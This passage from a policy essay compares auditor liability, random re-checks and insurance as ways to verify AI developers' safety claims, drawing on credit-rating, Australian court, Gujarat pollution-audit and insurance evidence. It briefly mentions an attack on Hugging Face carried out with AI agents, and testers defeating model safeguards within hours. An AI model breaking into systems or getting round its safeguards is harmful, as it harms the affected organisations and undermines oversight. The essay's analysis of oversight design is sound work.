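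The comparison involving Fitch supports this explanation. Ratings fell most in industries where Fitch was weak and Moody's and S&P had the most future income to protect. If the Act had simply corrected inflated ratings, ratings should have fallen most where Fitch competed strongly. Earlier research by Becker and Milbourn had found that Moody's and S&P inflated ratings more in those industries, apparently because they had less future income to protect there.

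### How far to trust the result

In the study's unadjusted figures, the average rating improved after the Act and false alarms fell from 44.8 to 39.2 per cent of ratings, because companies were recovering from the recession. Raters look harsher only after the researchers adjust for companies' debts, profits and other characteristics, so the result depends on that adjustment being right.

The measure of false alarms is also crude. Most speculative bonds don't default within a year, even in a recession, so counting false alarms is almost the same as counting low ratings. It is therefore strange that the odds of a false alarm rose much more than the odds of a speculative rating. The researchers used different statistical models for the two, and the size of the effect probably depends a good deal on the choice of model. They did get similar results when they allowed two years for a default.

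The study cannot show whether liability leads rating agencies to miss fewer failures, because no investment-grade bond in the sample defaulted within a year. The failures that had alarmed Congress were mostly in mortgage-backed securities, which the study does not cover.

Raters may also have become stricter because of the financial crisis. When the researchers ran the same test around the 2001 recession, they again found lower ratings and more false alarms afterwards. But that change was not tied to raters' reputations, and share prices reacted to downgrades as before. After 2010, the effect was concentrated where Fitch was a weak competitor, and it looked stronger when the researchers measured from later stages of the Act's progress through Congress. This makes the Act a more plausible cause, though not necessarily its liability provisions. The Act also let the SEC suspend a rater's registration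 for a whole class of securities if its ratings were inaccurate, which resembles the FRONTIER bill's threat to an IVO's licence.

Another part of the Act may explain why markets reacted less to downgrades. It ended an exemption that had let companies give raters confidential information they could not share selectively with others. Oxford Law Blogs' *Revision of Regulation FD under the Dodd-Frank Act* (2017) summarises a study finding that raters then became more likely to downgrade companies after earnings announcements. A downgrade that follows bad news should move prices less, however carefully the rater worked. But raters argued that the change would make little difference to their access to confidential information.

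*The Game Changer* finds that after the Act, companies near the boundary of investment grade were less likely to seek a third rating, usually Fitch's, and that third ratings gave investors less information. If the Act changed Fitch's role, Fitch's market share may be a less reliable measure of how much Moody's and S&P had to lose.

I would expect pressure on raters to do only harm if defensive ratings were the whole story, but an earlier episode turned out better.

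Dimitrov and colleagues cite Cheng and Neamtiu (2009), who found that rating agencies became more accurate and downgraded bonds sooner after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. The Act ordered a study of the agencies but did not make them easier to sue. They may have improved because they feared regulation, or because failing to foresee Enron's collapse had embarrassed them.

Defensive ratings can hurt borrowers. Arthur and Rabarison (2021) estimate in *Unintended Consequences of the Dodd-Frank Act on Credit Rating Risk* that companies with low ratings cut their borrowing and investment after the Act, compared with similar unrated companies. They apparently did so to avoid a further downgrade, which would have been expensive.

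### The Australian councils

An Australian court held the rating agency S&P liable for a forecast without deciding what the true risk had been. In 2006 the bank ABN Amro created a security that was in effect a ten-year bet on the cost of insuring companies' debts. The bet grew after losses, up to 15 times the money invested. S&P could rate the security AAA only if it defaulted in fewer than 0.728 per cent of simulations.

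The Federal Court of Australia's decision in *Bathurst Regional Council v Local Government Financial Services Pty Ltd (No 5)* (2012) describes how S&P reached its rating. One important input was volatility, or how sharply the insurance costs moved. ABN Amro told S&P that the historical average was 15 per cent, when it was about 28 per cent. S&P could easily have calculated the average itself but relied on the bank's figure. S&P also assumed that unfavourable market conditions would last one year. If it had assumed two years, the security would have failed the test.

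S&P had recognised that 15 per cent was too low by the time it rated a later version, but it gave that version an AAA rating without running the model. Thirteen councils in New South Wales bought about A$16 million of the notes and got back less than a tenth of their money in 2008.

Justice Jagot held that an AAA rating implied that S&P had reasonable grounds for its opinion and had reached it with reasonable care, and that neither was true. She ordered S&P, ABN Amro and the firm that sold the notes to the councils to each pay a third of the councils' losses. According to Jones Day's *Rating Agency Liability to Investors Upheld by Australian Federal Court of Appeals* (2014), three appeal judges unanimously upheld the finding against S&P. S&P did not know the councils' names, but it knew that investors in these notes would rely on its rating, and the councils had no means of checking it.

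The Federal Court of Australia's *City of Swan v McGraw-Hill Companies Inc* (2014) records that at least two councils sued S&P companies in 2013. But CMS's *Australian court confirms rating agency owed duty of care to investors* suggests that sophisticated investors, or buyers of simpler products, would find it much harder to show that a rater owed them a duty. The judgment shows that courts can examine a forecast, but it is not evidence that raters then made better forecasts.

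### The European rule

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) No 462/2013* (2013) gave investors and borrowers a right to sue rating agencies. Under *Article 35a Civil liability*, as published by ESMA, the EU's markets regulator, an agency is liable if it breaks one of a list of rules intentionally or through gross negligence and the breach affects a rating. An investor must also have reasonably relied on the rating.

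Because borrowers can sue too, a rater may have to pay for an unfairly low rating as well as an inflated one. In theory this should discourage defensive ratings, but Verheij (2021), in *Credit rating agency liability in Europe*, reports that investors and borrowers had brought few cases under the rule. Claimants bear a heavy burden of proof, national laws define key terms such as "gross negligence" differently, and the rule covers only raters registered in the EU. Verheij did not test whether the rule had improved ratings.

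### Certifying that an AI model's risk is acceptable

Suppose a law required an auditor to certify that the risk from Tarn's model was acceptable, and let victims sue if the auditor was wrong. The auditor might refuse to sign, as the rating agencies did. If every other auditor refused too, Tarn could not release its model, and the regulator would come under pressure to waive the requirement. The FRONTIER bill's immunity would make refusals less likely, but only by removing most of the liability.

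An auditor that did accept the job would have reason to exaggerate the risk. Exaggeration might do less harm here than it did with bonds. In the earlier example, an adverse report was better for society once the disclosure had more than a 29 per cent chance of being false. If the harm were ten times as large, that threshold would fall to about 4 per cent, and an auditor that looked overcautious might be about right. But if Tarn's customers discounted its warnings as investors discounted downgrades, they might ignore a correct one.

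The Bathurst judgment suggests a more workable duty. If Tarn argued that its risk was acceptable because its filters block 99 per cent of dangerous requests, the auditor could test that figure and might find that they block only 80 per cent. A court could hold the auditor liable for accepting the claim unchecked, and it would not have to decide the true probability of a catastrophe. It could also ask whether the auditor had changed an assumption only because the model would otherwise have failed. But the experts in Bathurst agreed on what a competent rater had to model, and AI auditors have no comparable consensus.

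Credit rating agencies also have a track record that AI auditors lack. Thousands of companies borrow money and some default every year, so investors can eventually see whether BB bonds default more often than BBB bonds. If an AI model's true risk of causing a catastrophe were 2 per cent a year, about 150 such models would have to run for a year to give a 95 per cent chance of at least one catastrophe. An auditor that had put the risk at 0.1 per cent could therefore keep its reputation for a long time.

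False alarms would be even harder to detect. A bond with a low rating still trades, usually at a higher interest rate, and investors can see whether the borrower repays. If a model stays off the market because an auditor refused to sign off, nobody finds out whether releasing it would have been safe.

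## Can changing who chooses, pays and re-checks the auditor do the work of liability?

Liability exposes an auditor to a loss big enough to outweigh the business it may lose by being honest. A government could instead stop clients from choosing and paying their auditors, and have somebody else repeat part of the work. Researchers tried this with pollution auditors in India, and false reports of compliance fell by about 80 per cent, although the auditors were no easier to sue. AI audits would be harder to reform this way, because there are few auditors to choose from and repeating a test of an AI model is more complicated than repeating a pollution measurement.

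### Pollution audits in Gujarat

Since 1996, factories in the Indian state of Gujarat that could pollute heavily have had to hire an auditor every year. The auditor visits three times, measures pollutants in the air and water leaving the plant, and reports to the plant and the state regulator. Audit teams must recertify every two years, no firm may audit a plant for more than three years in a row, and the regulator can decertify a firm for inaccurate reports.

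Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) found in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* that the system hardly worked. Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, but a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type of plant in the study, cost about 40,000. Many auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements. Auditors reported 73 per cent of readings for particles in smoke as just below the legal limit and only 7 per cent as above it. Independent engineers who measured the same chimneys found 59 per cent of readings above the limit.

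The researchers and the regulator then took all 473 plants in two industrial regions that appeared to need such an audit, and randomly chose about half for a new system. It ran for two years and had four parts:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use it.
2. A central pool paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
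3. Staff from independent engineering colleges repeated a random fifth of the auditor's readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning.
4. In the second year, pay depended on how closely the auditor's readings matched the repeated ones. The most accurate half of auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also re-measured some plants that were under the old system, so that the researchers could compare the two systems. Their estimates imply the following figures for all pollutants combined.

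| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Readings within the limit, according to the auditors | 85% | 67% |
| Readings within the limit, according to the re-checks | 56% | 62% |
| Gap | 29 points | 5 points |

Firms that audited plants under both systems at once were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as compliant at plants under the new one, so the new system did not work simply by attracting honest firms. Auditors still reported slightly too little pollution on average, rather than exaggerating it to be safe, as credit raters apparently did with risk after the Dodd-Frank Act. This is better evidence of accuracy than most studies of auditor liability offer, because the researchers could compare auditors' readings with independent measurements.

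Plants under the new system also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower, mostly because water pollution fell. Capping the most extreme readings lowers the estimate to between 0.11 and 0.14, though the researchers had reason to think those readings were genuine. The dirtiest plants made nearly all the reductions, and the share of readings within the limit barely changed. This fits how the regulator punished plants. It threatened closure or cut off electricity in more than 70 per cent of cases where pollution was over ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10 per cent of cases where it was less than one and a half times the limit. Tarn might likewise ignore an accurate adverse report if the penalty cost less than delaying its model.

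Because the researchers introduced the reforms as a package, they could not measure how much each part contributed. The best clue comes from pay for accuracy, which began a year after the other reforms. Auditors' pollution readings at plants under the reformed system then rose by 0.26 standard deviations relative to the other plants. But the new pay scheme began at all of these plants at once, so something else that changed between the two years could have caused part of the rise.

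Duflo and colleagues also had good reasons to expect the parts to work poorly alone. If the fee rose without re-checks, an auditor could keep the extra money and measure nothing. If re-checks were added without random assignment, plants could still choose lenient auditors, so a reputation for leniency would remain valuable. An auditor assigned at random would still skimp if the fee did not cover the work.

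The experiment did not remove the threat of punishment. Auditors may have feared losing their certificates or their place in a well-paid scheme, and two years may have been too short for them to start colluding with the re-checkers. The researchers tentatively estimate a cost of $1,300 per plant and a benefit of $7,300, but warn that these figures rest on strong assumptions.

### Why a re-check can deter more than a lawsuit

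In the model of Tarn's auditor, harm follows 5 per cent of false clean reports and the auditor pays damages in 40 per cent of those cases, so it pays for only 2 per cent of its false clean reports. If a second team repeated one audit in five, a false clean report would be ten times as likely to be re-checked as to result in damages, and nobody would have to be hurt first.

Suppose nobody can sue the $50 million auditor, but it loses future work worth $25 million if a second team finds a fault it missed or hid. The table shows what share of faults the auditor would find.

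| | Second team finds every fault | Second team finds half of faults |
|---|---|---|
| Tarn cannot drop its auditor | 60% | 20% |
| Tarn can drop its auditor | 20% | None |

Under liability alone, this auditor did not look for faults. Re-checks can therefore help when auditors are too poor to pay damages, but in this example a weak re-check combined with a free choice of auditor has no effect.

### Inspecting the auditor's files

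American financial auditors already face a milder form of re-check. Inspectors from the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board read the files of selected audits and look for work the auditor should have done but didn't. Some foreign governments have kept these inspectors out, so Lamoreaux (2016) could compare foreign auditors of US-listed companies by whether the board could inspect them. Those it could inspect issued more going-concern opinions and reported more weaknesses in their clients' financial controls, and their clients showed fewer signs of manipulating profits. But countries that admit the inspectors may differ from the others in other ways.

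DeFond and Lennox (2017) studied audits of companies' internal controls. Where inspectors had found more deficiencies in these audits, auditors later issued more adverse opinions to clients whose accounts turned out to contain errors. Those clients deserved a warning, which suggests that the auditors became more accurate and not just more cautious.

An inspector who read the file on Tarn's audit could see that nobody had opened the filter logs for the contractors' platform, at far less cost than repeating the audit. But the inspector would probably not notice that Tarn had forged the logs, and an auditor expecting an inspection might spend its time making the file look complete. Inspection also needs a file, which the Illinois law does not require auditors to keep.

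### Freedman's market and Scholl's objection

Andrew Freedman runs Fathom, a nonprofit that sponsored California's SB 813 and has promoted licensed IVOs across the country. He would let developers choose and pay their verifiers, and rely on competition and the threat of losing a licence to keep the verifiers honest. When Fathom (2026) welcomed the FRONTIER Act, Freedman called for "a competitive market of independent verifiers who are accountable for real-world outcomes". The government would set the goal, verifiers would compete to develop better tests of whether a model meets it, and a verifier whose work proved unreliable would lose its licence.

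Freedman and Hadfield (2026), in *AI labs shouldn’t be allowed to grade their own homework*, point out that most experts on the safety of the most advanced models work for the companies that build them. A market with steady demand for verification would give engineers and security researchers a reason to work elsewhere. Freedman's colleague Shana Mansbach also expects competition to improve the tests. According to Digital Watch's *Who Watches the Watchers Building Trust in AI Governance* (2026), she argued that verification would give a product a market advantage with buyers such as school superintendents.

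Keller Scholl thinks verifiers would compete to be quick and cheap, as rating agencies did for banks' business before 2008. He notes that Gillian Hadfield, Freedman's co-author, and Jack Clark of Anthropic proposed something similar in 2023, but that their private regulators could impose meaningful penalties on developers. Scholl says that in Fathom's version, a verifier can punish a developer only by cutting off its own income. If Tarn's verifier demanded an expensive repair, Tarn could switch to another verifier.

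Scholl also doubts that buyers would insist on strict verifiers. A building's buyer wants a strict fire code because a fire could injure or kill them. But a company that buys an AI model would bear only a small part of the harm from a catastrophe, so it may prefer a model whose developer has spent its time on useful features.

Freedman's best answer is that, under the FRONTIER bill, an IVO could lose its licence, and so its business, if models it had verified turned out to be too dangerous, even if it had worked carefully. That would be a much bigger loss than the $745,000 fine that Scholl cites for the accountants of FTX, the failed cryptocurrency exchange. Tarn also could not hide a bad report, because the government would get its own copy.

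But the government has to be willing to take the licence away. Scholl says that governments have deliberately avoided destroying large accounting firms because so few would remain. The same could easily happen with AI. Amuse on X's *National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents* warns that a shortage of approved verifiers could hold up developers for months, and notes that the bill would have a congressional watchdog review the market every year. If there were only three IVOs, each with a long waiting list, closing one could delay every large developer's next assessment. One advantage of a long waiting list is that an IVO would have less to fear from losing Tarn. Fathom's *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?* accepts that the field is still young and does not yet provide the trust AI needs.

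Random assignment would stop Tarn from shopping for a lenient verifier, but Scholl objects that it would destroy the competition that is supposed to produce better tests. Evidence from Gujarat suggests that this need not happen. Auditors there could not compete for plants, but in the second year the most accurate ones earned 50 per cent more per audit than the least accurate. A regulator could similarly pay accurate AI auditors more or assign them more work. Scholl is probably right about a market in which developers choose their auditors, but the competition Freedman wants could continue if someone else chose them.

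A re-check can reward auditors only for what the re-checkers know how to measure. If an auditor invented a test that found a danger the standard test missed, a second team using the standard test might report that the auditor was wrong.

### Who would pay and who would choose

Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote California's law on registering AI auditors, sees a conflict of interest when evaluators sign contracts with the companies they evaluate, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026). Banning fees that depend on the result would not remove the conflict, because Tarn could still hire a different auditor next year. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC that evaluators also need "a viable business model", and it is not obvious who would pay them if developers did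 not.

In its policy framework of June 2026, quoted in the California Assembly committee's analysis of SB 813, Anthropic calls for government or pooled funding so that evaluators can remain "financially independent of any given developer". Evaluators would also generally be free to publish their concerns, apart from confidential information. But each developer would still choose and engage its own evaluator. Duflo and colleagues expected that plants would still be free to shop for a favourable auditor if auditors were paid from a pool but plants continued to choose them.

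Who chooses the auditor probably matters at least as much as who pays. METR was unpaid when it investigated the Hugging Face attack, but its researchers still felt pressure not to discourage future invitations. A pooled fee would not have removed that pressure, but a right to investigate without an invitation might have.

The source of an auditor's funding also matters. Google prefers an industry-backed organisation, under federal oversight, that would set standards and verify voluntary audits (Walker 2026, *Read our white paper on a pragmatic approach to AI governance*). Such a body could collect a levy from developers and arrange re-checks. No single developer could then punish an auditor by withholding its fee, but developers as a group might still prefer lenient audits. Freedman and Hadfield want verification to be done outside any industry-run body. Public funding would avoid dependence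 on the industry but expose auditors to politics. Scholl doubts that verifiers' findings could stay out of politics, since vaccines have not, despite the evidence that they are safe.

Whoever ran the pool would also have to set a fee. In Gujarat, the researchers could start from the regulator's price list for collecting samples. AI audits have no such list, and their costs can be large, as the $400,000 worth of model access for the Hugging Face investigation shows. If the pool paid for less testing than an audit needed, the auditor would have the same reason to skimp as Gujarat's auditors had under the old system.

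Random assignment requires several auditors who can do the same job. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year, and more of them volunteered than the researchers needed. An AI regulator might find only two organisations qualified to examine biological risks. Picking one of them at random would still be better than letting Tarn choose, provided neither had other business with Tarn.

An AI auditor also needs time to learn how a developer's systems work. Duflo and colleagues suggest that assignments of more than a year may be better in complex settings such as financial auditing. A three-year appointment that Tarn could not end early would let the auditor learn Tarn's systems and report problems without losing the job. Tarn could still be slow to hand over logs, so the auditor would need a legal right to see them.

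Participation would have to be compulsory as well. Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* describes a model in which AI companies opt in. About 30 per cent of the Gujarat plants filed no audit in a typical year even though the law appeared to require one, and the researchers found signs that especially dirty plants were among them. AI developers with the most to hide would probably not opt in either.

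### What a second team would need

Re-checkers in Gujarat measured the same pollutants in the same places with the same methods. To repeat the biological tests in Tarn's disclosure, a second team would need the exact version of the model that the auditor tested, with the same settings and filters. Tarn would therefore have to keep a working copy. It would also have to let the team run it, which OpenAI did not do for the internal model behind most of the agents in the Hugging Face attack. The team would also need the original questions and scoring rules. Tarn should not see the questions between the two tests, because it could train the model on them.

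Even then, two careful teams might get different results because, as Mansbach pointed out on the same panel, a model's answers vary from one run to the next. In the earlier example, repeated runs of a test had a standard deviation of 3 points. If each team ran the test once, their scores would differ by more than 8 points about one time in twenty. So if the auditor reported a score of 17 and the second team got 24, the auditor might have done nothing wrong. If each team had averaged nine runs, a gap of more than 3 points would occur less than one time in twenty, and a gap of 7 would be strong evidence of an error.

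The results of safeguard tests also depend on how long the testers keep trying. Stephen Clare, a lead author of the International AI Safety Report, told the panel that British government testers could find a general way around a model's safeguards within minutes at the start of 2025, but needed seven to ten hours with the latest models. If Tarn's auditor stopped after five hours and the second team continued for ten, the auditor might report that the filters held and the second team that they failed. A fair re-check would have to fix the number of hours, the testers' skills and the tools they may use.

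The small number of audits is another problem. If twelve developers each had one audit a year and a second team repeated a fifth of them, most auditors would go a year or more without a re-check. Gujarat avoided this by re-checking individual readings. An AI regulator could choose ten findings at random from each audit, such as one test score or one day of filter logs. If a report contained 50 findings and five were false, a sample of ten would have about a 69 per cent chance of including at least one false finding.

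The regulator should score each of these findings separately. The Gujarat bonus was based on an average across pollutants, so a reading that was too high could offset one that was too low. Averaging would be a mistake for an AI audit, because a false alarm about hacking does not make up for missing a biological danger.

Somebody without a stake in the result would have to do the re-checks. The colleges in Gujarat were certified only for a different class of plant, so they never competed with the auditors they checked. If AI auditors re-checked each other, they might exaggerate a rival's errors to win its work, or overlook them, hoping the rival would do the same for them. A government testing institute would be a more natural choice, if it had enough staff.

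None of this would settle whether Tarn's remaining risk is acceptable. Two competent teams could study the same evidence and disagree, and the regulator could not measure which was right. It could still re-check the facts behind the judgment, such as the share of dangerous requests that the filters block. A re-check also would not compensate the hospital or the stranger who fell ill, but a published finding that the auditor had missed an obvious gap would make it much easier for them to prove carelessness in court.

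## Would an insurer verify safety claims better than a paid auditor?

Re-checks can expose a careless auditor, but they don't compensate the people it harmed, as insurance would. Some legal scholars think an insurer could also take over the auditor's job, because it loses money when it misjudges a client. Their argument works best for accidents common enough to affect an insurer's profits. Liability insurers have often checked their clients less than the theory predicts, and in the worst AI catastrophes an insurer would have little more at stake than an auditor.

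### Who pays when the filters were off

Tarn's auditor normally pays only if a court finds the auditor at fault. A liability insurer pays whenever Tarn owes damages that the policy covers, even if the insurer examined Tarn carefully before selling it the policy. A claimant still has to show that Tarn is liable, but doesn't have to show that the insurer made a mistake.

Suppose an insurer covers Tarn for up to $500 million, and Tarn has to pay its victims in 80 per cent of the cases where a false disclosure leads to harm. With the other numbers from the earlier example, a false disclosure costs the insurer $20 million on average (0.05 × 0.8 × $500m), twice as much as it costs the auditor worth $500 million. If Tarn fixes every fault the insurer finds and remains a client, the insurer will spend about $0.46 million on checks and find 90 per cent of faults, compared with 73 per cent for the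 auditor.

The insurer also has less reason to keep quiet about a fault. If one disclosure in ten is false, the insurer needs an average premium of about $2 million to cover its claims. Once it knows that Tarn's disclosure is false, it expects to pay $20 million, so it would rather lose Tarn as a customer than insure it at that premium.

But insurance also makes Tarn less careful, a problem economists call moral hazard. With full cover at a fixed premium, Tarn would save nothing by paying for a precaution, even one that prevented more harm than it cost. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) lists remedies for the insurer, including making the client pay part of each loss, adjusting the premium to the client's own risk, monitoring the client and refusing claims if the client broke the policy's terms. Insurance reduces harm only if these remedies make Tarn more careful than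 it was before it bought the policy.

### Weil's proposal

Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, proposed making insurers the verifiers of AI safety on 29 July 2026. The plan that Weil (2026), in *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, sets out would work roughly like this:

1. The law requires developers to carry liability insurance. The government sets the minimum amount and checks that insurers are solvent, but it does not have to judge any AI model itself.
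2. Before setting a price, the insurer examines the developer's computing power, test results and plans for deployment. It can hire its own specialists or pay an outside evaluator, and it charges more where the evidence is unclear.
3. The insurer writes safety conditions into the policy and monitors the developer while the policy runs. A large new training run, for example, or a decision to publish a model's weights (the numbers that anyone would need to run it) triggers a new assessment.
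4. The insurer discloses its risk assessment and is liable if the assessment is false.
5. The developer remains liable for the harm it causes. Passing the insurer's checks gives it no immunity.

Weil thinks Congress could do this by amending the FRONTIER Act, which already provides for licensed verifiers.

Tarn would still choose and pay its verifier, so it could shop for a lenient insurer as easily as for a lenient auditor. Weil's answer is that a lenient insurer would charge too little and lose money on claims, while one that charged too much would lose Tarn's business. This is a good answer for frequent losses, but an insurer can misprice rare ones for a long time before it notices. If a developer causes a covered loss once in 50 years on average, an insurer that charges half the right premium still has an 82 per cent chance of having no claims in its first decade. The manager who sold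 the policy may have received ten annual bonuses by then.

Weil answers doubts about pricing by noting that insurers covered satellites before any satellite had a loss history, and nuclear reactors before any insured reactor had melted down. These examples show that insurers will price a new risk, but not that they priced it correctly.

### When the loss is too large to insure

Weil concedes that premiums will not reflect the most extreme risks. Suppose Tarn's model has a one-in-10,000 chance each year of causing a $100 billion catastrophe. The expected harm is $10 million a year, but an insurer that covers only $500 million expects to pay just $50,000 a year. The insurer would be foolish to spend much more than $50,000 a year investigating the danger.

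This is why Weil wants insurers to disclose their assessments and be liable for false ones. For extreme risks, he accepts that an insurer has no more at stake than a paid auditor, so his plan relies instead on suing the verifier for a wrong report. A claimant would then have the same difficulty proving that an estimate of a tiny probability was false. Weil would also keep some public oversight of these risks.

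He argues that the precautions that reduce ordinary claims will mostly reduce catastrophic risk too. Better containment during tests, closer monitoring of agents and stronger security against model theft would reduce both, and the break-in at Hugging Face involved a failure of this kind of precaution. The argument seems right about hacking but weaker about biology. If most claims against Tarn came from leaked data and bad advice, its insurer would gain very little by rerunning the four biological tests.

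Weil suggests several ways to put more money behind the largest losses:

- **Shared liability.** Every leading developer would owe part of the damages for a catastrophe that any one of them caused. American nuclear operators have a similar arrangement under the Price-Anderson Act, in which an accident at one reactor can lead to a bill for all the others. Developers would then have a reason to care how careful their rivals were.
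- **A public backstop.** The government would share the cost above some level, as it does for terrorist attacks. The American terrorism scheme limits total payouts to $100 billion a year. Weil cites an estimate that COVID-19 cost the United States $16 trillion, or 160 times as much.
- **Punitive damages for near misses.** A court would make a developer pay extra after a small accident that could easily have been a catastrophe. If a practice led to 50 near misses for every $100 billion catastrophe, damages of $2 billion per near miss would make the developer face the full expected cost, provided that the near misses came to light and the developer could pay.

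If ten developers split every loss equally, each would pay for only a tenth of the harm it caused and might become less careful. The developer at fault should therefore pay first, and the others should cover only what it cannot pay.

Investors could also carry some of the risk. Tomei and colleagues expect that large AI accidents may create a market for catastrophe bonds, whose buyers lose money if a specified disaster happens. They warn that the event that triggers payment may not match the actual losses. A bondholder with a small share of Tarn's risk would also be very unlikely to inspect its filters.

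### Wiring, boilers and cars

Most of Weil's historical cases are successes. In 1894, fire insurers backed a laboratory to test electrical equipment, because they had to pay when faulty wiring burned down a building. It became Underwriters Laboratories (UL), whose mark now appears on billions of products. Manufacturers now pay for the tests, and Weil thinks this still works because a bad product usually hurts the people who bought it. With AI, much more of the risk falls on people who didn't buy the product.

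UL worked for insurers as an evaluator and did not insure the buildings itself, so its early history supports letting insurers hire the evaluator more than it supports making them do the evaluation. UL also tested objects that failed often and in ways engineers could reproduce.

Boiler insurance is a closer match, since the same company could inspect a boiler and pay if it exploded, as the Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company did from 1866. Engineers later wrote a common safety code, and states made it law, so it is hard to say how much of the improvement in boiler safety came from insurance. Inspectors also can't spot a dangerous capability in an AI model by looking at it, as they could a corroded boiler plate.

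Weil's best-known example is the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which car insurers fund to crash-test cars. Insurers pay claims every day, so they soon learn which cars cause expensive accidents. But their customers are drivers, not carmakers, so General Motors cannot get a better rating by switching insurers. Under Weil's plan, Tarn would be both the customer and the company being examined. In a closer copy of the car system, the insurers of hospitals and banks would jointly pay to test the AI models their clients use.

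### Insurers that did not check

The most worrying precedent is directors' and officers' (D&O) insurance, which covers lawsuits against the people who run a company. Almost every American public company buys it. In *The Missing Monitor in Corporate Governance*, Baker and Griffith found that D&O insurers did not monitor how companies were run, even though an insurer that pays for misconduct should want to prevent it. According to Insurance Journal (2007), they interviewed brokers, underwriters and others in the business, and learned that insurers neither provided help with preventing losses nor required clients to get it. The insurers even let clients choose their own defense lawyers.

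Baker and Griffith blame this partly on who buys the insurance. Managers buy it with the company's money for their own benefit, so they have little reason to prefer an insurer that supervises them. Premiums did not provide much discipline either. *Failed Governance* (2018), an essay on the pair's later book, reports their finding that D&O premiums did not vary with risk.

Another explanation, from Verstein's *Changing Guards* (2022), is that insurers ignore bad management because they can recover their losses from the same client in later years. This would badly weaken Weil's plan. If Tarn's insurer paid a $500 million claim and then recovered $400 million through higher premiums, a false disclosure would cost it only $4 million on average instead of $20 million. It would then spend about $0.14 million on checks and find half of the faults instead of 90 per cent. Verstein proposes requiring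 companies to change insurers regularly. That would stop the insurer from recovering its losses, but an AI developer's new insurer would have to learn its systems from the beginning.

The D&O evidence is not decisive against insuring AI developers, because bad management is hard to define in a policy, whereas an insurer can check whether a filter is running. Weil would also make insurance compulsory, but Tarn's managers could still prefer an undemanding insurer.

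Scholars who favour what Trout calls "regulation by insurance" can point to insurers that have enforced safety codes, audited clients and paid for safety research. Omri Ben-Shahar and Kyle Logue, in an article that the Cato Institute published in shortened form, argue that government regulators usually know no more than private ones and are not paid for their performance. On the other side, Trout cites Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz, whose examples include insurers that underpriced policies to win business and insurers that encouraged clients to tick boxes or hide information. He observes that both camps, himself included, had mostly kept collecting examples. More examples on either side would do little to establish how often insurance makes clients safer.

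An insurer can also protect itself without making anyone safer. *The Dark Side of Insurance* describes insurers that shift losses to their clients or to victims, and suggests that insurers may want some risks to continue because they sell protection against them. In Tarn's case, the insurer might refuse to pay the victims because Tarn had told it that the filters covered every platform, even though the insurer was supposed to catch that false statement. A law that relied on insurers would have to bar that defence.

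Cyber insurance is the closest modern comparison, because software also changes quickly and the same flaw can affect thousands of companies at once. Tomei and colleagues think it has improved the pricing of risk and encouraged better security, since insurers can charge careless companies more or turn them away, but they offer no data of their own. Insurers did raise their prices after ransomware attacks (in which criminals lock a company's files and demand payment) caused heavy losses around 2020, and many began to require extra login checks. But they had sold cover for years without requiring such basic precautions, and an AI insurer that also waited for heavy losses could act too late. From 2023, the Lloyd's insurance market in London also required its cyber policies to exclude some damage from attacks by states, so the largest losses were again the hardest to insure.

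### Insuring the statement itself

Joshua Ronen, an accounting professor at New York University, designed a scheme that is closer to this problem than Weil's. In *A proposed corporate governance reform* (2006), he proposed that a company buy *financial statement insurance*, which would pay investors if the accounts turned out to be materially wrong. The insurer would hire the auditor instead of the company.

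First, an expert assesses the company for the insurer. The insurer then offers a maximum amount of cover at a certain premium, and shareholders vote on how much to buy, if any. The auditor examines the accounts afterwards. If it gives a clean opinion, the policy takes effect. Otherwise the company gets no cover unless it can negotiate new terms, which it has to publish. Investors always see the amount of cover and the premium, so a company with doubtful accounts reveals this by paying more or going without.

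When a claim arises, an independent expert decides whether the accounts were wrong and how much investors lost as a result. Nobody has to prove that the company or auditor intended to deceive.

Suppose Tarn had a similar policy for customers who relied on its two sentences. When the gap in the filters became known, an expert would confirm that the second sentence was false, and the insurer would pay the hospital the $3 million it spent on replacing the model. The hospital would not have to prove that the auditor was careless or knew about its purchase, and nobody would have to fall ill first. Under Weil's plan, the insurer pays only if Tarn is liable for harm, so it might never pay for a false sentence that caused no harm. But Ronen's method needs an expert who can tell whether a statement was wrong. It could cover filter logs and test scores, but probably not a claim that the remaining risk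 was acceptable.

The auditor's client would also change from the company to the insurer, which might give it work at dozens of companies. If the auditor missed a serious error at one of them, it could lose all that work and be sued by the insurer. Ronen argues that liability now does little to deter auditors because companies compensate them for the risk of being sued. He expects auditors under his scheme to demand firmer evidence, and accepts that this might discourage managers from ventures whose results are hard to verify.

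Dontoh, Ronen and Sarath modelled the scheme mathematically in *Financial Statements Insurance*. Managers in the model benefit from attracting investment, but each company's true rate of return is hidden. When the benefits are large enough, managers choose the least reliable accounts they can. If capital costs 5 per cent, investors then lose $3 on every $100 they put into a company that returns 2 per cent, and forgo $4 on every $100 they keep out of one that would have returned 9 per cent. Published premiums help them tell the two companies apart. This result depends on insurers pricing the risk correctly, which D&O insurers apparently failed to do.

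The cover would also be too small to give the insurer much reason to prevent a loss. Ronen expects companies to buy cover equal to their *expected* loss, an assumption made partly to show that insurers could afford the scheme. If a company had a 2 per cent chance of costing its investors $1 billion, the expected loss would be $20 million. A policy of that size would repay only 2 per cent of the loss if it happened.

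No insurer had offered the cover voluntarily by December 2014, according to an article in The Economist excerpted in NYU Stern's *Prof. Joshua Ronen on accounting reform* (2014). Ten years earlier, Cunningham's *Choosing Gatekeepers* had identified several obstacles: the idea was new and complicated, American states regulate insurance while federal law governs company accounts, and a large scandal might bankrupt an insurer that many companies depended on. He suggested letting companies experiment with it if their shareholders agreed. The policy would have replaced the liability of the auditor and the company, but not that of directors or lawyers.

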